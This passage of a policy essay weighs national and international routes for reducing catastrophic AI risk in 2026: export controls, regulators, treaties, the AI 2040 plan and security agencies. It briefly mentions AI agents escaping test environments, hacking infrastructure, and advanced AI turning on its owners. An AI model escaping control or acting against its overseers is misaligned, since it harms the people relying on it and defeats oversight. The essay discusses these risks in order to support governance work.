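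Chip rules have better prospects, because Congress can attach them to the annual defence bill, which it almost always passes, and the House leaders of both parties have supported this. But strong powers are of little use if officials hesitate to apply them. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips, until lawyers for its supplier Nvidia contacted them and the case went to another department. Commerce says it followed the proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November, after weeks of press coverage.

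The National Governors Association proposed on 22 November that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope, while states keep authority over how people use AI in areas such as consumer protection, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division would be sensible if there were a strong federal law on catastrophic risk. Without one, it could leave oversight of that risk to the federal government, which isn't providing it.

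### Britain and China

The British government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but Britain still has no such law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' cooperation. Since October the government has budgeted more money for testing but gained no new powers over developers. The institute is the best place to take a technical finding that needs checking. Someone who wants a binding duty on developers should approach ministers and the MPs who can press them. Any such law would still face the difficulty that most frontier developers are American.

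China regulates AI largely through its Cyberspace Administration, which also controls online speech. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI that can influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so a model can pass without being tested for loss of control. The rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, including those a company develops or uses only internally. A revised cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for monitoring of AI risks but is far less specific than these rules.

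The Chinese government can compel its AI developers more easily than almost any other government can. But foreign organisations have little access to the officials who would decide, and a proposal may do worse if it looks American. Foreign organisations will usually do better to share technical work with Chinese researchers whom those officials already consult.

### States without frontier developers

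Most countries have no frontier developer, but some can still influence one. A government can require a precaution as a condition of selling in its market, and this works if the company would lose more by leaving than by complying. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in a mid-sized country. It will probably accept a reporting duty that costs $1 million, but it would leave rather than delay a release worldwide at a cost of $500 million. Such a country can reasonably ask for incident reports, and it can join other countries if it wants more.

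In the EU, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a national regulator in Lisbon or Vienna is the wrong place to complain about one. But national governments vote on changes to the law and take part in the AI Board, which coordinates how the Act works in practice. A well-placed official from a small member state can raise a subject at the Board that a larger country has ignored.

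Control over chip supply is rarer and more powerful. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides whether it may export them. Under American pressure, the government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is similarly important. Officials in these countries usually think of chips in terms of trade and security, so an adviser would need to know those subjects as well as AI.

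Diplomatic influence depends less on a country's size, as the Norwegian prime minister's text messages to other leaders showed. Chairing a meeting also gives a country temporary influence. Ireland hosted the EU's AI summit and chaired the AI Board in November, but the board will now elect its own chair for a two-year term. An organisation that relied on Irish officials to set the board's agenda will therefore need new contacts.

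A small country can also hire good testers. The order against Fable 5 began with a finding by researchers at Amazon, so a discovery by a small institute might have as much effect if it reached the right people in Washington. The institute would need access to the models, though, and the EU's wait for Mythos shows that even a large market doesn't guarantee access.

If a state has none of these advantages, a campaign there will seldom reduce catastrophic risk by much. A ministry may be friendly and easy to reach because it has no decisions to make. The work can still be worthwhile if a local group has few other options, or if the country is about to pass a law that others may copy. Australia's promised duty to report AI incidents could be such a law. Otherwise, a national campaigner might do more good by helping people in Brussels, Sacramento or Washington.

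| Aim | Body to approach first | What it can do in December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how developers use models internally | California's Office of Emergency Services | Receive regular risk summaries under SB 53 | Companies write the summaries themselves |
| Make companies report more incidents | EU AI Office; legislators in California and New York | Demand information; amend the state laws | Companies don't always notice incidents |
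| Remove a dangerous model from a large market | EU AI Office and the commissioner above it | Evaluate the model, order corrections and restrict access | Few staff and fear of a dispute with Washington |
| Stop an American model worldwide | US Commerce Department and the White House | Use export controls | The decision depends on a few people, who may have other aims |
| Bind all American frontier developers | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and Republicans open to it | Draft a law and hold hearings | A presidential veto |
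| Improve audits at the largest companies | White House AI task force and the companies | Shape the accord's first standards by 31 January | No penalty for breaking a promise |
| Get a technical warning checked | Britain's AI Security Institute | Test models and advise ministers | No power over developers |
| Restrict the supply of advanced chips | US Commerce Department and Congress; the Dutch government | Refuse export licences and tighten the rules | Lobbying by chip companies |
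| Limit military uses | Defence ministries | Set their own rules for using AI | Secrecy and rivalry between states |
| Influence Chinese developers | The Cyberspace Administration, through Chinese experts | Withhold approval for public services | Little access for foreigners |

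## Choosing among international bodies

The main reason to look beyond national bodies is that a rule binding only American or only Chinese developers leaves the other country's developers free to catch up. But in her 2018 workshop with Baum, Leung gave three reasons to expect little from multilateral institutions such as the UN.

### Leung's objections and Baum's reply

Multilateral institutions assume that states have the authority to make cooperation work. Leung thought this assumption failed for AI because the actors that matter most are large companies and the security side of government, which have little place in these institutions. In the transcript by Leung and Baum, an audience member added that a country's diplomats may not know what its security agencies are working on.

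She also thought that UN bodies had a fairly good record only in building norms and setting standards that spread through an industry, so she was more hopeful about ISO than about the UN's political bodies. She thought UN bodies were far too slow, and that a few companies or governments dealing with each other directly would get results sooner.

Baum accepted much of this but argued that the UN is unusually good at bringing countries together to talk, even if it can't dictate what they agree to or enforce it afterwards. He thought informal conversations and norms could still make countries less competitive about AI.

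Recent events partly support his defence. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November 2026 at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen and expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December. But they had agreed on their most concrete measure, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, in Washington in September, without a multilateral host. Company leaders have also addressed the UN, which weakens Leung's first objection, though the security agencies are still mostly absent.

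Negotiations can also move much faster than Leung suggested. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, and Swedish monitors detected the fallout before it did. Five months after the explosion, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention requiring governments to warn other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them. It came into force a month later. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on such warnings the year before, so the negotiators already had a text to work from.

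The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement moved at the more usual pace. Governments decided to negotiate it in December 2021, while a pandemic was killing millions, and adopted it in May 2025 with the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines still unfinished. Giving a warning demands little of a government, whereas sharing vaccines costs money and leaves fewer for its own voters. How much a treaty demands of governments may therefore predict how quickly it is negotiated better than the number of countries involved does.

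### Whether AI is more like ozone or climate change

When Leung asked for a case in which an international conversation had changed what states did, an audience member suggested the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut production of gases that destroy the ozone layer. Leung doubted that it had changed much, because states had clear reasons to stop making the gases and hardly any reason to continue. She thought the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which was meant to do something similar for greenhouse gases, had come nowhere near its goals because countries had strong economic reasons to keep emitting. She expected cooperation on AI to be even harder, since AI is profitable in so many ways and some people don't believe in the danger.

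An example shows why the cost matters so much. Suppose each of two countries can take a precaution worth 6 units to itself and 6 to the other. If the precaution costs 3, each country gains by taking it, whatever the other does. If it costs 10, each gains 2 when both take it, but a country that leaves the precaution to the other gains 6. Neither then has a reason to act unless failing to act brings a penalty of more than 4.

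Leung probably underrated the Montreal Protocol, which penalised countries that stayed outside by barring members from trading ozone-depleting gases with them. A later fund paid poorer members' costs. The Kyoto Protocol had much weaker enforcement of its targets, and the United States never ratified it.

AI includes both kinds of problem. Telling a rival that one's AI agents have escaped requires fairly little sacrifice and could prevent a war. Slowing down frontier development requires a large one, and a country that does it alone may lose its lead. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a reason why a country might still benefit from slowing down alone. Nuclear weapons hardly endanger the country that owns them, but he thinks that under current conditions advanced AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their owners.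 If slowing down brought a country 11 units of benefit and 10 of loss, it would be worth doing even alone. The US government doesn't seem to share this view. According to VOA, Trump called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen, although he added that it had some bad elements.

Baum thought the difficulty might depend on which AI a treaty has to restrict. If the dangerous systems came from a separate branch of research, countries could give up that branch and keep the profitable part. Leung doubted that anyone could separate the two. So far she looks right, because the skills that make a model useful to programmers also help it find ways to break into other people's computers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were also the same model with different safeguards.

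### What treaties have achieved

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of whether treaties work and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in those fields. The treaties that had an effect seemed to work more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes.

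This is bad news for a treaty on catastrophic AI risk, which would be a security treaty and hard to enforce against the United States or China. But the result averages very different agreements, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded as an environmental treaty. It is also hard to measure how well a treaty prevents something that has never happened. The finding on trade suggests writing AI precautions into agreements about goods that countries want to buy, such as advanced chips, because the seller can then stop selling if the buyer breaks the agreement.

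Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five security agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses. Their main conclusion is that such agreements need strong verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union, a member, secretly built biological weapons until defectors revealed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance because it feared it would expose companies' trade secrets, and AI developers would raise the same objection.

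Agreements with inspections have also had problems. The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 before inspectors found it. Iran accepted limits in 2015, and the IAEA was reporting that it complied when the United States left the deal in 2018. The chemical weapons agency can send inspectors to any of its 193 member states, but Syria still used chemical weapons, and the other members suspended some of its rights. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites for decades, and a joint commission settled their early disputes. Russia stopped the visits in 2022 and blamed Western support for Ukraine.

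Inspections therefore help a country find out whether others are cheating, but they give it no reason to stay in an agreement it no longer wants. Wasil and colleagues chose their cases for their resemblance to AI, and could not observe how many weapons states would have built without the agreements. Negotiators can learn about particular mistakes from five such cases, but cannot use them to estimate the odds of success.

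They also describe how agreements divide power. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the rest, taking regional balance into account. An AI agency would probably need something similar, because the United States and China are unlikely to accept a body in which they can be outvoted on everything. But giving every member a veto can also prevent a body from acting. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, decides by consensus, and Russia has used this to block updates to the arrangement's control lists.

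### The main forums

Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that hasn't agreed to them, and both the United States and China can veto its decisions. The other forums rely on persuasion or on their members' own laws.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Summarise evidence without prescribing policy | A mandate to report every year |
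| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Any UN member, with companies and civil society contributing | Host discussion | More than 1,500 written submissions |
| OECD and G7 reporting framework | Mostly wealthy democracies, and companies that volunteer | Ask companies questions and publish the answers | Public reports by leading developers, and new questions on whistleblowers and unreasonable risks |
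| Network of AI security institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China | Compare methods and test models together | Joint testing exercises |
| ISO and other standards bodies | National standards organisations, including the American and Chinese ones | Write standards that laws or contracts can make compulsory | A 2023 standard on how organisations manage AI |
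| Small groups of states | Whoever agrees to join | Coordinate their own laws, spending and purchases | The Paris Call of November 2026 |
| Direct US–China talks | The two governments | Anything that both accept | A dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel |

The forums that include everyone tend to have the least power over developers, but each forum is useful for different things. The UN panel's report can help diplomats from 100 countries understand loss of control, and governments will quote it because the UN commissioned it. To get developers to disclose a particular fact, it would be better to suggest a question to the OECD. The security institutes are the best place for a new method of detecting deception in models, because their staff can try it out.

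Standards deserve more attention than they get. They suit the one kind of work that Leung thought multilateral bodies did well, and both American and Chinese organisations already sit on the committees that write them. But a committee may take years to write a standard. Most existing AI standards also deal with a company's procedures, and a developer can follow good procedures and still train a model that nobody can control.

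### What governments agreed between September and December 2026

That autumn, leaders of about 20 countries and the EU called for control of frontier AI models. Critics at home can now cite the call against them, but like other declarations of this kind, it doesn't oblige any country to pass a law or any company to change a model.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump repeated this position in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Any proposal for a world regulator will therefore fail for now, although the US government has been willing to deal with Beijing directly.

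#### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the US promised another exchange by November and China promised one in November.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times)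 found no major breakthrough.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders talked about AI within the deadline, but news reports of the summit describe no separate session of the dialogue. Both governments could count the summit as the exchange, which would meet the wording of the promise even if no experts compared tests.

The best-known result of the summit is an understanding about military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. China's state news agency quoted a broader statement from Xi, that the two countries should ensure that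 AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The understanding is unwritten, so it binds neither side, and it doesn't define which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define these, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has only ten seconds to approve a strike doesn't really make the decision, even though he or she is involved in it.

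The incident channel also lacks definitions. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an incident means a stolen model, a cyberattack that uses AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. These details would matter if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing would need to know within hours whether the attack was deliberate, and Washington might not know until the company told it.

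The convention that followed Chernobyl offers a model for AI. It specifies which accidents a government must report and what the report must contain, and it requires every member to name a contact who can receive warnings. The same provisions for AI could be drafted in a few pages. In the United States, Bessent's public role suggests that the draft should go to the Treasury.

Neither government has let the talks interfere with competition. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to talk, according to The Straits Times. If so, a strong new Chinese model could make him less willing to talk. Chan thinks an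 AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, many of them by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting declaration, as did ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

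Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers are to share what they know about risks and provide ways to shut their models down. Evaluations should cover loss of control as well as misuse, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. The declaration also sets no common limit on acceptable risk, so a company could report that its model is dangerous and still release it without breaking its commitments.

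Segerie's organisation, CeSIA, said that the call lacked teeth. It does, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) labels it a diplomatic statement. But its advantage over the call by some 20 states is that developers signed it themselves and made specific promises. Someone can check in a year whether the directory exists and includes OpenAI's results.

### The agreement in AI 2040

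The AI Futures Project proposes a far more ambitious agreement. In its AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China agree around 2029 to stop AI from rapidly improving itself, and the rest of the world follows. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* (2026), each country first declares its computing power, and everyone temporarily stops training new models while negotiations continue. Research then resumes slowly. The countries pause again in the mid-2030s, once AI can match top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, ten years later than it would without the agreement.

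Kokotajlo describes four principles. The first is to buy time. The second is transparency, with developers publishing how they train models while customers' conversations stay private. The third is that companies and countries that are behind can catch up, so that no small group controls the most capable systems. The fourth is that, if the agreement fails, the parties can reverse their progress by destroying data centres built since it began.

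Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it was doing so, without a world regulator. The plan's supporters think this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare and inspect. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre.

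A government might still run a secret project. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writing as a member of the team, estimated that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. The team puts the chance of it building AI at the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and considers the open collapse of the agreement a much greater danger.

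The team puts the odds that anything like the plan happens at 5–20%, and the odds that the agreement then lasts to 2040 at roughly even. Together, these imply about a 2.5–10% chance that the agreement is made and survives until then. Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even under the plan, but defends it as better than the alternatives.

Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. This objection is largely about bargaining, since both countries may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. The plan offers China access to American research and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks Washington would reject those concessions. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring can't solve this, because the two sides would be arguing about the terms of an agreement rather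 than about cheating.

He also doubts that either state could carry out its part. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private data centre owners to cooperate, and the Chinese Communist Party would have to open sensitive projects to foreign inspectors. The scenario moves from prototypes to worldwide inspections in about three years. According to Friedman, the project concedes in its own assessment that core work on inspection and monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

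A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if voters and politicians became frightened enough to want such a deal, the US government might take over the AI companies. The scenario leaves out such a takeover, which would change who negotiates and what an agreement has to control.

Mowshowitz replies that political change often looks impossible until it happens. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted that governments would soon order people to stay at home and hand out trillions in cash. He adds that countries have signed many agreements containing concessions that had seemed out of the question. This is a good reason to prepare a plan that nobody would adopt today. But each government imposed lockdowns only on its own territory, and governments needed more than three years to reach a weak international agreement in response to the same pandemic. A frightened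 government can act quickly and still not trust an inspector from a rival country.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is another detailed proposal besides *AI 2040*. It contains the full text of a draft treaty that would halt dangerous AI development until it could continue safely. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose losses on its industry. It also concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

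Friedman would begin with narrower obligations that both sides can reverse, such as notifying each other of incidents, testing jointly for a few catastrophic capabilities and keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions. The talks of autumn 2026 fit that approach better than they fit AI 2040. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Someone who hopes for a US–China agreement may therefore do more for it by working on an American law, such as the FRONTIER Act, than by attending conferences on treaties.

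### What forums can achieve without the United States or China

Forums without the US government can still reach American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call even though the US government did not, so the countries that signed can now ask for test results and publish the names of companies that refuse. The declaration needs a deadline, a standard form and somebody to run the directory. Macron leaves office in spring 2027, and his successor may not care about the project, so an organisation with a proposal should also take it to Canada, Norway or another signatory.

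Countries can also combine their markets. A developer that earns $50 million a year in one mid-sized country would leave rather than accept a delay that costs it $500 million. If 11 such countries made the same demand together, leaving would cost it $550 million a year, and the delay would become the cheaper choice. Each government would be tempted to make a private deal to keep its access to the developer's products, so the group would need to agree in advance on a common rule for when a company refuses. The EU is better placed to do this than an informal group, because its members already share a law and a regulator.

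International bodies can also usefully write texts for the United States and China to use later, as negotiators used the IAEA's guidelines in 1986. The OECD published a definition of AI incidents in 2024, and its members could adapt it to cover agents that escape during tests or cross a border. If a serious incident alarms Washington and Beijing, their officials will have little time to write definitions. They may also accept a third party's text more readily than one written by the other side.

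The same applies to verification. Inspectors will need devices that can show how a data centre is using its chips without revealing trade secrets. Concern about trade secrets has already helped to defeat inspections for biological weapons. Britain, Canada or Japan could pay for prototypes and invite both American and Chinese engineers to try to fool them. This would require a research budget, one or two export licences and very little diplomacy. If the devices didn't work, governments would find out before relying on them in a treaty.

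Some middle-sized countries could eventually bargain for a place in the talks. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests in any agreement about computing power, and the AI 2040 deal would need every country that controls part of the chip supply chain. Their diplomats will negotiate better if someone has already explained what a slowdown would require and what their companies would lose.

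None of these forums can stop an American or Chinese developer from training its next model, so an organisation whose only request is a slowdown should spend little time in them. Sending a general warning to the UN's Global Dialogue is a particularly poor use of time because the Dialogue has already received more than 1,500 submissions. A small organisation will usually get more from a forum where a few named officials are drafting a text and have asked for comments.

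## Approaching security officials and experts from rival states

Security agencies are the most likely to respond to a warning about AI by racing to build it, because they look for technologies that could give their own country, or an enemy, a decisive advantage. An intelligence officer who hears that AI could wipe out humanity also learns that it could be the most powerful weapon ever built.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) report seeing this reaction. They and people they know in policy and research have repeatedly met people who heard about large-scale AI risks and, in response, wanted their own group to develop AI faster. The evidence is anecdotal, and in some cases the enthusiasm may have been temporary.

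### Leung's two questions

In the 2018 workshop, Leung thought that disagreements about approaching security agencies came down mostly to two questions. The first is whether the agency can develop the technology or take control of someone else's. The second is whether its staff can take in a warning about long-term danger, or will treat whatever they hear as help in seeking a military advantage.

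Leung thought agencies were more competent than people assumed, and that it was safer to overestimate them anyway. She wanted to believe that defence officials could heed a warning, but she knew of no precedent for it and many for the opposite. Her questions lead to different advice in four situations.

| | Staff can take in a warning | Staff look mainly for an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can build or take over the technology | Explain the whole danger, make a specific request and stay in touch for years | Discuss only the reliability and security of systems it already uses, and avoid talk of decisive power or a rival's progress |
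| The agency can do neither | Help it to buy AI carefully, and ask it to pass the warning to stronger agencies | Spend little time there, but check again if its budget or legal powers grow |

Leung would have put the American agencies in the top right cell. Few of them could have trained a leading model in 2018, but an agency can now get access to one by signing a contract with a company that has one. When Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. The defence ministry of a country without a frontier developer may still belong in the bottom row.

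It is hard to tell whether a security agency is worth engaging. One way to find out is to start with a narrow technical subject and listen to the questions officials ask. An official who asks how a system fails and who would notice the failure is a better prospect than one who asks how far ahead China is.

Even if an official listens carefully, their superiors may be careless, and Leung doubted that a warning would travel reliably up a hierarchy. If each person who passes it on has an 80% chance of preserving its caution, the caution survives three handovers only about half the time. A one-page note that the official can forward unchanged would help.

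Leung was happy for officials to learn what AI can and can't do in technical terms, and thought that people who didn't care about a risk would ignore a warning about it. She worried more about officials learning of significant new capabilities, because they might then want to have them.

### Baum's reply

Baum was less worried because officials who worked on AI had already heard that it might take over. The idea had been in the headlines for years, partly because of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An outsider might reinforce the idea but would not be introducing officials to it.

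He also pointed out that officials within one country differ greatly in technical knowledge, ideology and interest in the subject. He advised meeting people and finding out which conversations go well before saying anything sensitive. This takes a long time, so people have to build the relationships before they need them. Leung largely agreed about that.

In the meantime, Baum kept to messages that could do little harm if misunderstood, such as that AI should not behave unpredictably or cause unintended damage. That message already applies to the autonomous weapons that officials deal with.

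He preferred to raise the subject through the reliability of AI near nuclear weapons. Some vehicles that deliver these weapons contain AI, and AI also affects the cybersecurity of the computers that commanders use to control the weapons. Security officials pay close attention to anything that could change the nuclear balance. Those who work on nuclear weapons are also used to thinking about very unlikely, extremely destructive events, which is how many people see catastrophic AI risk.

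They are already cautious about automation, too. Baum gave the example of a new American stealth bomber that would be able to fly without a crew. He said the air force still expected to keep a person on board whenever the plane carried a nuclear weapon, in case something went wrong. He recommended that newcomers learn such details. For instance, fighter planes gain much more from better AI than the slow bombers that carry nuclear weapons, and officials will soon stop listening to an adviser who confuses the two.

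When Leung asked how this would reduce AI risk more broadly, Baum said it introduced the idea that AI might not do what people want. That is a modest gain, because an air force can keep a pilot in a bomber without forming a view on whether a company should train its next model.

But the subject has led to agreement between rivals. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and two years later Trump and Xi reached their broader, unwritten understanding about military decisions. Neither side gave up much, since few generals want a machine to start a nuclear war, and this is one reason the subject suits a first conversation.

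### The Einstein–Szilard letter

The best-known case of scientists alerting a government to a decisive technology is a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted most of it and Albert Einstein signed it. They warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October, but it began with a few thousand dollars for experiments and moved slowly. British calculations in 1941 did more to persuade the US government that a bomb was practical. The letter helped to start the American weapons programme, but the government might well have started one without it.

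The comparison with AI fails in an important way. Einstein and Szilard wanted the government to secure uranium and speed up research, so Roosevelt did not misunderstand them when he started a programme. The US government also had no nuclear programme before their letter, whereas security agencies already buy and use AI. And the bomb mainly threatened the enemy, while a loss of control over AI would also threaten the country that built it, so an official who believes the warning has a reason to hold back that Roosevelt lacked.

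The comparison holds better for what the scientists believed about their rival. German scientists had told their war ministry about nuclear explosives that April, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Allied investigators had found evidence of this by late 1944, but the American project continued. Einstein later said that he would not have acted had he known the Germans would fail. A claim that a rival is ahead can start a programme that continues even after the claim turns out to be wrong.

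### What security institutions did in 2026

#### The Department of War dispute

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the American government's classified networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department demanded permission to use them for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 the department formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

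Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August a California judge ruled for the company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the law in that case concerned sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. It held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive.

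The majority accepted that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is Baum's argument about unpredictable AI, except that here the unpredictability comes from a safeguard. An adviser who talks to the military about reliability should therefore explain that a system can be reliable because it stops in situations it was not designed for. Otherwise an officer may take reliability to mean that the system always fires.

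A think tank close to Trump used Anthropic's own warnings against the company. In a filing that supported the Pentagon, the think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Leung had a similar fear, that a warning about AI would strengthen the people who want fewer limits on its military use.

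Other security experts took Anthropic's side. In October, 17 former senior officials asked the court to reconsider. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. The officials argued that the ruling would discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This supports Baum's point that security experts don't all think alike, though they had all left office.

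Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

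#### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its task is to make sure that the United States "continues to lead the World" in AI, in Trump's words, and to protect Americans' interests. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

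One of its members is Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports. He had celebrated the ruling against Anthropic, writing that it meant "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The Justice Department has a related task force, which will advise on how to promote AI without "burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its memorandum describes misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, but not accidents with a developer's own systems.

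Clayton's group also has to report on AI's risks within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. It will consult public interest groups, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). An outsider could use the consultation to explain how AI agents have escaped from test environments and what an agency should check before running them on its own networks. That subject fits the Force's mission, and an outsider can discuss it without making claims about who will win a race.

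#### The supply chain pact

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a promise to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026).

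The text of the US-led pact on AI supply chains refers to "hostile actors" and does not name China. But Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* describes plans for a joint list of technologies, from chip design to rare earths, that need more protection from Chinese influence. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings".

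The pact could reduce some risks. One of the proposed working groups deals with AI security and resilience, and better security makes it harder for criminals or a reckless government to steal advanced AI. But the pact also divides countries into blocs, which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Britain signed it two weeks before its prime minister called for an international agreement on AI.

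#### Which fear came true

Leung was mostly right about how security institutions would interpret AI. The Defense Department treated a company's safeguards as a threat, and Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of staying ahead. There is much less evidence that outsiders' warnings caused these reactions. The department wanted Claude because it was useful, and the pact extends an American initiative that began in December 2025. Officials could see for themselves that AI was powerful, so they would probably have acted much the same if safety advocates had said nothing.

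### Whether drawing attention is still dangerous

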